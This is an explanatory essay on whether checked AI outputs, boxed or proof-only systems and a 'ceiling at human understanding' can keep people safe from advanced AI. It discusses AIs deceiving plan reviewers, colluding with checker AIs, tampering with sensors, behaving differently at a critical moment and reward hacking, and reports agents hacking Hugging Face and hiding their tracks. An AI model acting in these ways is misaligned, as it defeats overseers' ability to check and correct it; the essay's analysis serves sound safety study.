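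Researchers can already test how often people miss mistakes in AI-written research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty work without telling them it is faulty. If they miss fairly simple flaws, they will probably miss subtle ones too. The paper's author now thinks the experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that something similar might.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team has an AI hide errors in a large collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. They also want agents to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. Another agent would read only those studies and try to predict the original conclusions. Its success would show how much the new studies had preserved.

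Poor results in the contest would show that reviewers' current methods are too weak, not that any necessary argument is beyond them. If reviewers kept doing well as the AI hiding the errors became much more capable than they were, that would be good evidence for Carlsmith's optimism. The contest should include sets of papers that are individually sound but share a doubtful assumption, because reviewers who check each paper separately would miss it.

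## Could checked outputs alone protect people from dangerous AI?

People wouldn't have to settle whether a powerful AI is safe if they could lock it up and use only the work they had checked. A laboratory could run the AI on an isolated computer, ask it for a vaccine or security software, and release the result only after its experts had approved it. In a 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this approach can't protect people from dangerous AI, because they couldn't check any output powerful enough to protect them.

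### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues that if one laboratory keeps its AI too weak to be dangerous, another will soon build a dangerous one. He concludes that somebody has to use AI to perform a "pivotal act", his term for a very large task that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is using tiny machines designed by the AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act would need, not as a recommendation.

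The rest of the argument has three premises:

1. People can't perform a pivotal act today, so an AI that finds a way to do it must be using facts that people don't know.
2. People who don't know those facts can't work out everything the AI's plan would do.
3. People can be sure a plan is safe only if they can work out everything it would do.

If all three are true, no plan can be strong enough to prevent the catastrophe and also checkable before anyone carries it out.

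Yudkowsky argues that people in the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not know that it would produce cold air, because it relies on physical laws they didn't know. This is worse for the judge than the flaw in Wentworth's one-hose air conditioner, which buyers could have understood but overlooked. Yudkowsky thinks people also understand the human mind poorly, so an AI might influence its readers in ways they couldn't recognise. In that case, even reading the output could be dangerous.

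### Facts people can recognise when they see them

People may be unable to do something because it would take them too long, not because they lack a fact. One reader who revisited Yudkowsky's list in 2026 gave computer security as an example. AI models were already much better at it than the reader was, and could read all of a program's code and test dozens of unusual cases overnight. But as of April, the reader thought the models did almost nothing that would be hard to understand if they explained it.

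Even when an AI finds a new fact, people may recognise that it is true as soon as they see it. An AI found the first known counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, and anyone who knew some algebra could then check it. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify such outputs "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development.

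The people in the thirteenth century could also have switched on the air conditioner, given electricity, and felt the cold air without knowing any physics. But they would have learned from this test only that the machine cools a room. For decades, manufacturers filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chemicals called CFCs. The machines worked, and engineers understood them thoroughly, but chemists didn't warn until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

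### Which effects people have to foresee

People missed an enormous side effect of CFCs, damage to the ozone layer, but governments agreed to phase the chemicals out and the layer is recovering. Missing such an effect isn't always fatal, so Yudkowsky's third premise is too strict. People mainly need to rule out catastrophic effects that they couldn't reverse.

People can sometimes predict that a product's unexpected effects would be temporary without predicting much else about it. The polyester company's enzyme can't copy itself, so any unexpected effects will stop soon after the factory stops making it. The effects of machines that spread across the world to burn GPUs would have no such limit.

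Yudkowsky's best reply is that the AI may be trying to deceive the people checking its plan, in which case it would hide the harmful part where they were least likely to look. He adds that people couldn't fully guarantee a plan's safety even if its author were a human no smarter than themselves who was trying to fool them. A commenter on the 2026 reassessment applied this to the machines that burn GPUs. People might be able to understand the design in principle, but they could need months or years to be sure that the machines would attack only GPUs and not people or the AI's off switch, and they might not have that long.

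Christiano agrees with part of this. He considers it a serious difficulty that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check its work, in ways so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise the tampering even after studying the AI's plan for a very long time. He also accepts that some harmful actions may have no visible consequences for years.

Other AIs could help people check a plan by looking for problems in it, but Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AIs to cooperate with each other against people. For instance, the checker might approve a dangerous plan in return for a share of what the planner gains. Christiano replies that developers don't have to rely on the checker's motives, because they can keep training until they get an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. A reviewer of their dispute was unconvinced, because an AI could compete honestly almost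 all the time and then behave differently at one critical moment, when it would be too late to correct it.

A weaker version of Yudkowsky's argument therefore still holds. People probably can't check a plan with vast, irreversible effects if a much more capable AI may be trying to fool them. Whether this rules out protection through checked outputs depends on whether protection requires such a plan.

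### One decisive act or many smaller ones

Christiano thinks the search for a single pivotal act is misguided. Aligned AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and using up what he calls "free energy", the easy opportunities a dangerous AI might exploit to grow explosively. A small example is an unpatched server, which an AI could take over to run copies of itself. He also points out that a company able to destroy everyone's GPUs could impose anything else it liked, and that governments would correctly see the company as a threat to their existence.

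An example with invented numbers illustrates how much small measures could reduce risk together. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody's AI causes a catastrophe, and that people adopt ten measures, each of which independently cuts the remaining risk by a fifth. The last row instead assumes that a fifth of the original risk comes from developers whom none of the measures affect.

| | Risk per year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years |
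|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| Ten measures | 1.1% | 10% | 42% |
| Ten measures that some developers escape | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |

No single measure is decisive, but together they reduce the ten-year risk from 65% to 10%, which supports Christiano. The last row is closer to Yudkowsky's worry, because adding more measures there could never reduce the ten-year risk below about 18%. Even in the middle row the risk keeps accumulating, so people would still need something to end the dangerous period, which Christiano hopes alignment research will do.

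People could also try to reach the developers who escape. Yudkowsky wrote that about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. The 2026 reassessment argued that governments could hold AI back for longer than that if they were serious, because building a frontier model takes the close cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. A commenter replied that a treaty would help a lot, but someone in a small country with enough GPUs would eventually build the AI anyway.

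Yudkowsky advises people to "back off and augment", meaning they should stop building stronger AI until they have increased human intelligence. Greater intelligence would presumably also make them better at checking an AI's plans.

### A machine that outputs only proofs

Some designs try to avoid the problem by limiting what an AI can give people. In the strictest design, people write down a theorem and the AI looks for a proof. A simple program checks the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and is then destroyed, so nobody reads anything the AI wrote.

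This leaves the AI very little room to influence anyone. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, while a 300-letter enzyme design carries about 1,300 bits, because each letter stands for one of 20 amino acids. An AI could hide something harmful in the enzyme, but with one bit it can only decide whether to supply a valid proof.

In an invented dialogue, Alice proposes this design, and Bob agrees that it might be safe but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He guesses that such a machine would have put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but alignment theory only a week or a month ahead, because the hard part of alignment theory is working out which theorems to prove. If Alice let the AI suggest the theorems as well, it would have much more room to steer people towards a dangerous design.

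The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 supports Bob's view, since it has given people no obvious protection from AI. But Bob seems to underrate proofs about software. Other programs could come with proofs of their reliability, as Breitner's proof checker does. For instance, there could be proofs that a web server never runs a stranger's commands, or that a hospital's system never releases records without permission. These would be real protection against an AI that breaks into computers, if people had stated the requirements correctly. They wouldn't stop an AI from persuading an employee to hand over a password, or stop another company from building a dangerous AI.

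### Science without people, and knowledge without an agent

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes two less restrictive designs. In the first, called STEM AI, developers would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's inner workings, to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. A model that had learned nothing about people would be much worse at tricking them.

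STEM AI could produce medicines and other technology that people could test, and these could help protect them from some of the things a dangerous AI might do, such as releasing a new virus. But it couldn't help with alignment, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. Hubinger warns that STEM AI could even increase the danger if its inventions made advanced AI easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned.

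It is also unclear whether developers can separate abilities this way. The 2026 reassessment argued that AI companies spend billions on training models in particular skills, which then improve much faster than others. A commenter replied that this works only up to a point, and that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers. So far, general-purpose models have done much of the impressive work in science. The GPT-6.2 model that designed proteins for OpenAI can also hold a conversation, so it has learned a great deal about people.

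In Hubinger's other design, microscope AI, developers train a model to predict some body of data, check that it isn't pursuing any goal, and then study what it has learned. The model never acts. People make the decisions themselves, using what they have learned from it. The grandmasters who learned chess concepts found inside AlphaZero did something similar on a small scale.

It is hard to tell a model that only predicts from one that also plans. A model that can answer "What is the best thing for this person to do now?" probably has to search through possible actions, and this search is much like planning. The transparency tools would also have to detect planning before the model became able to hide it.

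Hubinger thinks microscope AI could be good enough when people have to make a few very important decisions, such as how to run a company or what AI research to pursue. People might also learn from it how to build other systems safely. It would be little use for making millions of small decisions cheaply. For example, a security team could learn from it how attackers think, but it couldn't disconnect an infected computer within seconds.

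### Two flaws in PHP

Finding and fixing flaws in ordinary software is the kind of modest protection that Christiano's reply relies on. In October 2026, people learned that security researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), the flaws had survived for years and could have let attackers take control of servers without logging in. AI helped researchers build working attacks and helped defenders test the fixes.

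People could evaluate this work well. A working attack shows that a flaw is real, and if the attack fails after the fix, that is good evidence that the fix works. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked one day before their scheduled disclosure. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, and many operators took their websites offline as a precaution. Somebody may have known about the flaws before the leak, because *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October. These attempts became widespread shortly after the fixes came out, when many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP.

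The PHP fixes protected only the servers where they were installed. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether they had installed it. Defenders have to find every unpatched server, because attackers need only one. A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

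The outcome still seems better than if nobody had looked for the flaws, because an attacker's AI might then have found them before there was a fix to install. The activity was widespread, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) describes successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers as of 26 October.

### Weaknesses too dangerous to publish

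PHP's developers could fix its flaws with a new release, but weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption take much longer to deal with because people have to replace the method wherever they use it.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used an AI model to find better attacks on two encryption methods, and published them. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was extremely easy to check because anyone could run the code and see whether it worked, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog. The other was a subtler improvement, and even with a Lean proof, experts often need to check the theorem's statement for a result like that.

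Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced more serious findings on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies named no algorithms and will not publish their methods.

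Experts could still evaluate the work. Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). But everyone else has to trust the experts, which makes disagreements hard to resolve. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies reported no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Outside cryptographers could probably tell which assessment was closer to the truth if the methods were published, but attackers would then have the methods too.

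Defenders have a safer alternative in the newer US standards, which rely on different mathematics and aren't affected by the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Both companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. That seems right, but nobody knows how much time. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months, so a third may also find some, and it may not disclose them.

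A cryptographer may need only hours to confirm that an attack on an encryption method works. But deciding when it is safe to publish the attack requires predicting how quickly banks, hospitals and governments will replace their encryption, and guessing who else already knows about the attack.

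## Is a ceiling at human understanding a safety feature or a defect?

People can refuse to carry out a plan they can't check. A ceiling at human understanding makes this refusal a standing policy, limiting an AI to actions and plans its overseers can understand. MONA builds such a limit into training, which also keeps the AI from learning good strategies that its overseers wouldn't have approved. A laboratory could also set a limit by telling its physicists to reject any accelerator design they can't follow.

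A strict ceiling at human understanding would let people use only what they can explain, while a looser one would let them use anything they can test safely, explained or not. Under the strict version, doctors would have had to wait until the 1970s, when researchers explained how aspirin works, to prescribe a drug that went on sale in 1899. Some of the arguments for a ceiling support only the looser version.

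### What the ceiling should protect

The most direct argument that the ceiling is a safety feature is that a plan nobody understands may be brilliant or disastrous, and the overseer can't tell which. Refusing all such plans loses the brilliant ones but also keeps out the disasters. If the AI learned only from its overseers' approval, refusing them may lose little. If overseers approved plans they couldn't follow because the plans looked impressive, the AI would probably learn to write impressive nonsense. Brilliant plans that nobody understands are more likely to come from training on results, which brings back the risk of reward hacking.

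But people also approve harmful things that they think they understand. Engineers understood how refrigerators that used CFCs worked and still missed the damage to the ozone layer. A ceiling may also make overseers complacent, because a clear explanation feels like evidence of safety, and an AI can write a clear explanation of almost anything. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI-written safety documents can look coherent when nobody really understands them.

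Barrett and colleagues propose testing the person who decides whether to release an AI system. That person would have to explain the case for the system's safety, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, then list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers applied the method to an imaginary company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They haven't tried the tests on real decision-makers, so nobody knows whether passing them leads to better decisions.

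A second argument for the ceiling is that people can notice and reverse errors in work they understand. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a more readable model had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The researchers couldn't tell what similar rules the network had learned, so they chose a simpler model. In 2015 one of them, Rich Caruana, and his colleagues published a readable model that was about as accurate as the best alternatives. Doctors could find the asthma rule in this model and remove it.

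This argument's weakness is that limiting what people approve doesn't limit what the system can do. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes how roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July and at times tried to cover their tracks. The agents didn't submit the attack for approval, so an overseer who rejected every plan they couldn't understand wouldn't have stopped it. Somebody who stole a model could also use it without its developer's ceiling. A ceiling therefore has to be combined with restrictions on which computers, accounts and equipment the AI can reach.

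Understanding a decision also lets someone answer for it. An official who approves a dam should be able to tell the people living below it why it won't burst. Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit, so a bank can't give its model's output as the only reason.

Requiring a human signature can make somebody answerable for a decision they didn't control. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the nearest employee takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. The paper adds that an organisation can be responsible for something it didn't understand, if it had a duty to find out. Accountability is therefore a good reason for somebody to understand the risks and who will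 bear them, but they may not need to understand how every part of the plan works.

The last argument is that people who understand an AI's work keep the competence to take over from it. The evidence is mixed, because approving work is different from practising it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes could explain part of the fall, but understanding what the AI was pointing at apparently didn't preserve the doctors' skills, even though they could see it exactly.

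Whether AI help weakens people's skills seems to depend on how the AI is designed. Zhu and colleagues cite Bastani and colleagues, who found that people did worse on their own after unrestricted AI help, and Kestin and colleagues, who found that a structured AI tutor helped people learn. Regular practice without the AI, like pilots' emergency training in simulators, may preserve more competence than a ceiling would. Zhu and colleagues think people would need understanding even if AI made fewer mistakes than humans, because people would still have to work out what they want and govern themselves. But they don't think people have to understand every discovery.

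### The price of refusing

The main objection to any ceiling is that it leads to deaths. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a manifesto from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm claims that any slowing of AI will cause preventable deaths, which it calls "a form of murder". It is right that refusing a plan can harm people. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year and a ceiling delays it by two years, 20,000 people die who could have lived.

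A ceiling that allowed clinical trials wouldn't cause that delay, though, so the objection is strongest against the strict version. It also applies to the looser version when people can't test a plan without carrying it out, but those plans could do the most harm.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expects a limited AI to provide "almost all the benefits". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he gives the example of a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors diagnosed about 20% at best. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, so the gap was larger than it would be in a hospital. A later test can often show whether a diagnosis was right, so the example is evidence that people can benefit a lot from AI below the ceiling, but not that AI above it would add little.

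### When is an opaque plan worth the risk?

The two sides could in principle settle their disagreement about a particular plan with a simple rule. People should accept an opaque plan only if its expected gain is greater than the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 1,000, the chance of disaster has to be below 10/1,000, or 1%. (If people get the gain only when there is no disaster, the exact figure is 10/1,010, or 0.99%.)

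The relevant gain is how much an opaque plan adds over the best plan people understand. If the laboratory's physicists have an understandable accelerator design worth 8, an opaque one worth 10 adds only 2, and it is worth using only if the chance of disaster is below 0.2%. Improving the work that people can evaluate therefore makes opaque work harder to justify.

The last column of the table below shows how many similar plans would have to go ahead without a disaster before people could be 95% confident that the chance of one was low enough.

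| Choice | Extra gain | Loss in a disaster | Highest acceptable chance of disaster | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque plan or nothing | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| Opaque plan or an understood plan worth 8 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Opaque plan with the possible loss limited | 10 | 50 | 20% | 14 |
| Opaque plan with an enormous possible loss | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

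A record like this is probably the best evidence people could have about a plan they can't evaluate. But it is reliable only if the earlier plans were of the same kind as the new one, any disasters had become visible by the time people counted them, and the AI doesn't behave differently when more is at stake. The most serious limitation is that people can safely collect such a record only from plans whose failures they can survive. They could safely try 14 opaque accelerator parts, but not 300,000 microbes that might each spread across the world.

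Other sources of an estimate are weaker. The AI's own estimate is as hard to check as its plan, and a second AI might share the first one's errors. Like the ten reassuring papers, studies of whether the AI is trustworthy in general may all depend on one mistaken assumption. These sources seem unlikely to justify a figure like 0.001%.

People can often limit the loss from a failure more easily than they can estimate the chance of one. Nobody in the laboratory has to understand the second accelerator to know that thick concrete will contain its radiation, or that the budget limits what the laboratory can lose. If those limits reduce the loss from 1,000 to 50, the physicists can accept a fairly high chance of failure and build it, so a strict ceiling would be a defect here. But nobody can limit the loss from the polyester company's landfill microbe or safely collect a record for it, so refusing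 to release it until people understand it is a sensible safety feature.

The rule also has to include the danger of refusing. Suppose there is already a 5% chance of the same disaster, with a loss of 1,000, and the opaque plan would remove that risk. Refusing then has an expected loss of 50, so the plan is worth accepting if its own chance of causing the disaster is below 6%. This is the best argument for exceeding the ceiling in an emergency. It also gives people a reason to be suspicious of claims that there is an emergency, because a company that wanted to use an opaque plan could exaggerate the danger of refusing it, and an AI that had learned to win approval might do the same.

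Finally, a risk that looks acceptable once may not be acceptable if taken repeatedly. If people accept 100 plans that each have a 0.9% chance of disaster, there is about a 60% chance of at least one disaster. If the disaster would be permanent, the loss should include everything people would have gained afterwards. If refusing a plan would lead to 20,000 deaths and a disaster would kill eight billion people, accepting the plan would mean fewer expected deaths only if the chance of disaster were below one in 400,000.

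### Limits that people already use

Microsoft has drafted one of the most explicit limits from a large AI company. On 14 September 2026, it opened a six-week consultation on a Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. The code's overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

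*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a compliance consultant's reading of the draft code, reports that a model must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors. When it works on its own, it has an agreed stopping point and needs new permission to go further. It should have no more access to a computer system than the task needs. If it can succeed only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task. Reuters adds that the models must communicate in ways people can understand.

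The draft sets a weaker limit than a full ceiling at human understanding. These clauses would let people follow what a model is doing and stop it, but wouldn't require anyone to understand a plan before the model carries it out. The draft is closest to the argument that people should be able to notice and reverse errors. Microsoft isn't training its models on it yet, and plans to use a revised version from 2027. Hennis notes that the code describes itself as a "north star", not a guarantee of how models behave now.

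Suleyman had already given reasons for the limit in November 2025, when he told Albergotti that developers would have to give up some capability to keep people in control, which he called "a very tough tradeoff". He thinks people need to control AI in language they understand, and they can't read the columns of numbers that models use internally. In his essay, he writes that nobody has given him a reassuring answer about how to guarantee the safety of a system that keeps getting smarter than people. He therefore prefers AI that works on particular problems, such as medicine or clean energy, with real limits on its autonomy. He would put avoiding harm before speeding up progress.

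Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

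These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Hennis points out that Microsoft's code doesn't change anyone's duties under the Act. Like the code, Article 14 requires people to understand the system well enough to control it, but doesn't require them to understand the reason for every output.

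In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for a stricter limit. She thinks people should stop using models they can't follow for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, and use readable models instead. She doesn't accept explanations added afterwards as a substitute, because a simple explanation that always matched a complicated model could replace the model, and one that doesn't always match is sometimes wrong about why the model made its decision.

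Rudin also argues that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the data are meaningful facts in a table. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict whether people will commit another crime. It can use more than 100 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues found three short rules, based only on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone who thinks it is unfair to use a person's sex can see that the rules use it, and can object.

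This evidence is fairly convincing for courts and banks, where even complicated models don't predict people's behaviour very well, but much less so for other uses. Nobody has found three short rules for designing an enzyme or writing a working program, and large neural networks are better at such tasks because they can use patterns too complicated for people to write down. A strict ceiling would probably reduce performance only slightly in the cases Rudin emphasises, but greatly in protein design, where people can test the result anyway.

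Aviation has almost the opposite limit, because international rules now require pilots to follow an automatic warning system even when an air traffic controller contradicts it. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew received an automatic instruction to climb and the other to descend. A controller who didn't know this told the first crew to descend. They followed the controller's instruction, both aircraft descended, and 71 people died in the collision.

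Pilots have no time to check whether a collision-warning system is right, so requiring them to understand each instruction would be dangerous. Instead, people have judged the system in advance, as they do with a trading program's limits. This is much easier than judging an AI that can invent new plans, because a collision-warning system gives simple instructions by rules that engineers understand.

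### Would the limit last?

A company that drops the ceiling and follows an opaque plan may get all the benefit while other people bear most of the risk. Suppose the gain is 10 and the loss is 1,000, but the company would bear only a tenth of the loss. The company could then profit on average by accepting up to a 10% chance of disaster, although society as a whole should accept no more than 1%. If five rival companies each accept one plan with a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%.

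Suleyman acknowledges this difficulty in his essay, writing that less safe forms of superintelligence may be able to "develop faster and operate more freely". In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might run away from people, and called this "kind of a novel position in the industry". Microsoft may lose less by keeping this promise than its rivals would. Other companies develop the strongest models, and Microsoft's code doesn't cover other companies' models that it hosts. A customer who finds Microsoft's own model too restricted might switch to a less restricted one without leaving Microsoft.

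Competition could also help to preserve the ceiling. Albergotti argues that Microsoft's business customers aren't asking for superintelligence and would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability". If a hospital or bank will pay more for a model it can control, a company that gives up control may lose business. But customers can reward only the reliability they notice, and they are unlikely to notice whether a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

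Even without rivals, the people approving the work may stop paying attention. Review is already a bottleneck at software companies, and reviewers at one of them increasingly approved changes without comment. In a worse case, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system had picked out the claims for them to refuse. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is right, the company could say that a doctor had approved every refusal, though no doctor could have understood a claim in that time.

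A good AI makes this problem worse, because its reviewers rarely find anything wrong. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer reads 20 each working day, they will see a dangerous one about once every two years. Few people could stay alert for that long. Barrett and colleagues add that pressure to release systems quickly reduces scrutiny. And if models write down less of their reasoning, even an attentive reviewer will have less evidence to judge by.

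Airport X-ray machines can show security staff fake images of weapons in passengers' bags, which keeps the staff alert and records how many of the fakes they miss. A company could test its reviewers in the same way by slipping faulty plans into their work. If reviewers caught only a third of these plans, the company would know that its ceiling gave little protection. But planted faults can test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of, and reviewers might learn to recognise which faults are planted.

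### Making it a shared rule

Suleyman wants AI companies to coordinate, and told Reuters that the attack on Hugging Face was "a warning shot". Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that Suleyman thinks this would mean telling outsiders how capable each company's models are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development at about the same time, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. A slowdown could give people more time to evaluate AI's work, but it wouldn't stop them from acting on work they hadn't evaluated.

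If every developer had to keep to the same ceiling, none would lose business to a rival by complying. But somebody would have to check that they comply. An inspector can count a company's chips or test whether a model shuts down on command, but can't easily see whether a manager understood a plan before signing it. Tests like those Barrett and colleagues propose could help, since an inspector could ask the manager to predict what would happen if one part of the plan failed. It would also be more practical to inspect only decisions whose effects people couldn't reverse, because there are far fewer of them.

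Governments could instead make companies pay for all the harm they cause. Even without an inspector, a company that expected to bear the whole loss of 1,000 would have a reason to keep the chance of disaster below 1%. This could work well for a poisoned river or a failed power grid. It would do little to prevent a disaster that cost more than the company owned, or that left nobody to sue it.

Some people want a stricter rule. Albergotti mentions that in October 2025 hundreds of prominent people, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a ban on superintelligence. Under a ban, inspectors would not have to judge anyone's understanding, but they would have to decide which systems counted as superintelligent. The ban would also rule out benefits from such systems that people could have tested safely.

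### A ceiling that can rise

The ceiling could rise above what people can understand today. Christiano expected overseers and their AI systems to improve together, and the MONA paper says better oversight would allow an AI to take longer steps. Zhu and colleagues describe the boundary between what people can and can't explain as provisional. If critics, debate or teaching let people judge more kinds of work, the AI could do more without leaving the range they can judge, and much of the loss from the ceiling would be temporary.

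People might raise the ceiling because they feel more capable, even if they aren't. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who researched an AI's answers grew more confident in the wrong ones as well as the right ones. A developer should therefore raise the ceiling only after its reviewers, with the new help, have caught more of the faults planted in that kind of work. It should also be willing to lower the ceiling if they start catching fewer, for instance because a new model shows less of its reasoning.

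The polyester company could start by having its AI adjust enzymes that its biochemists already understand, then have it design new ones for them to test in a sealed tank. Before considering the release of a microbe, the company could give its biologists several safety files with serious hidden flaws. If they approved any of them, they would not be ready to approve the microbe's actual safety file.
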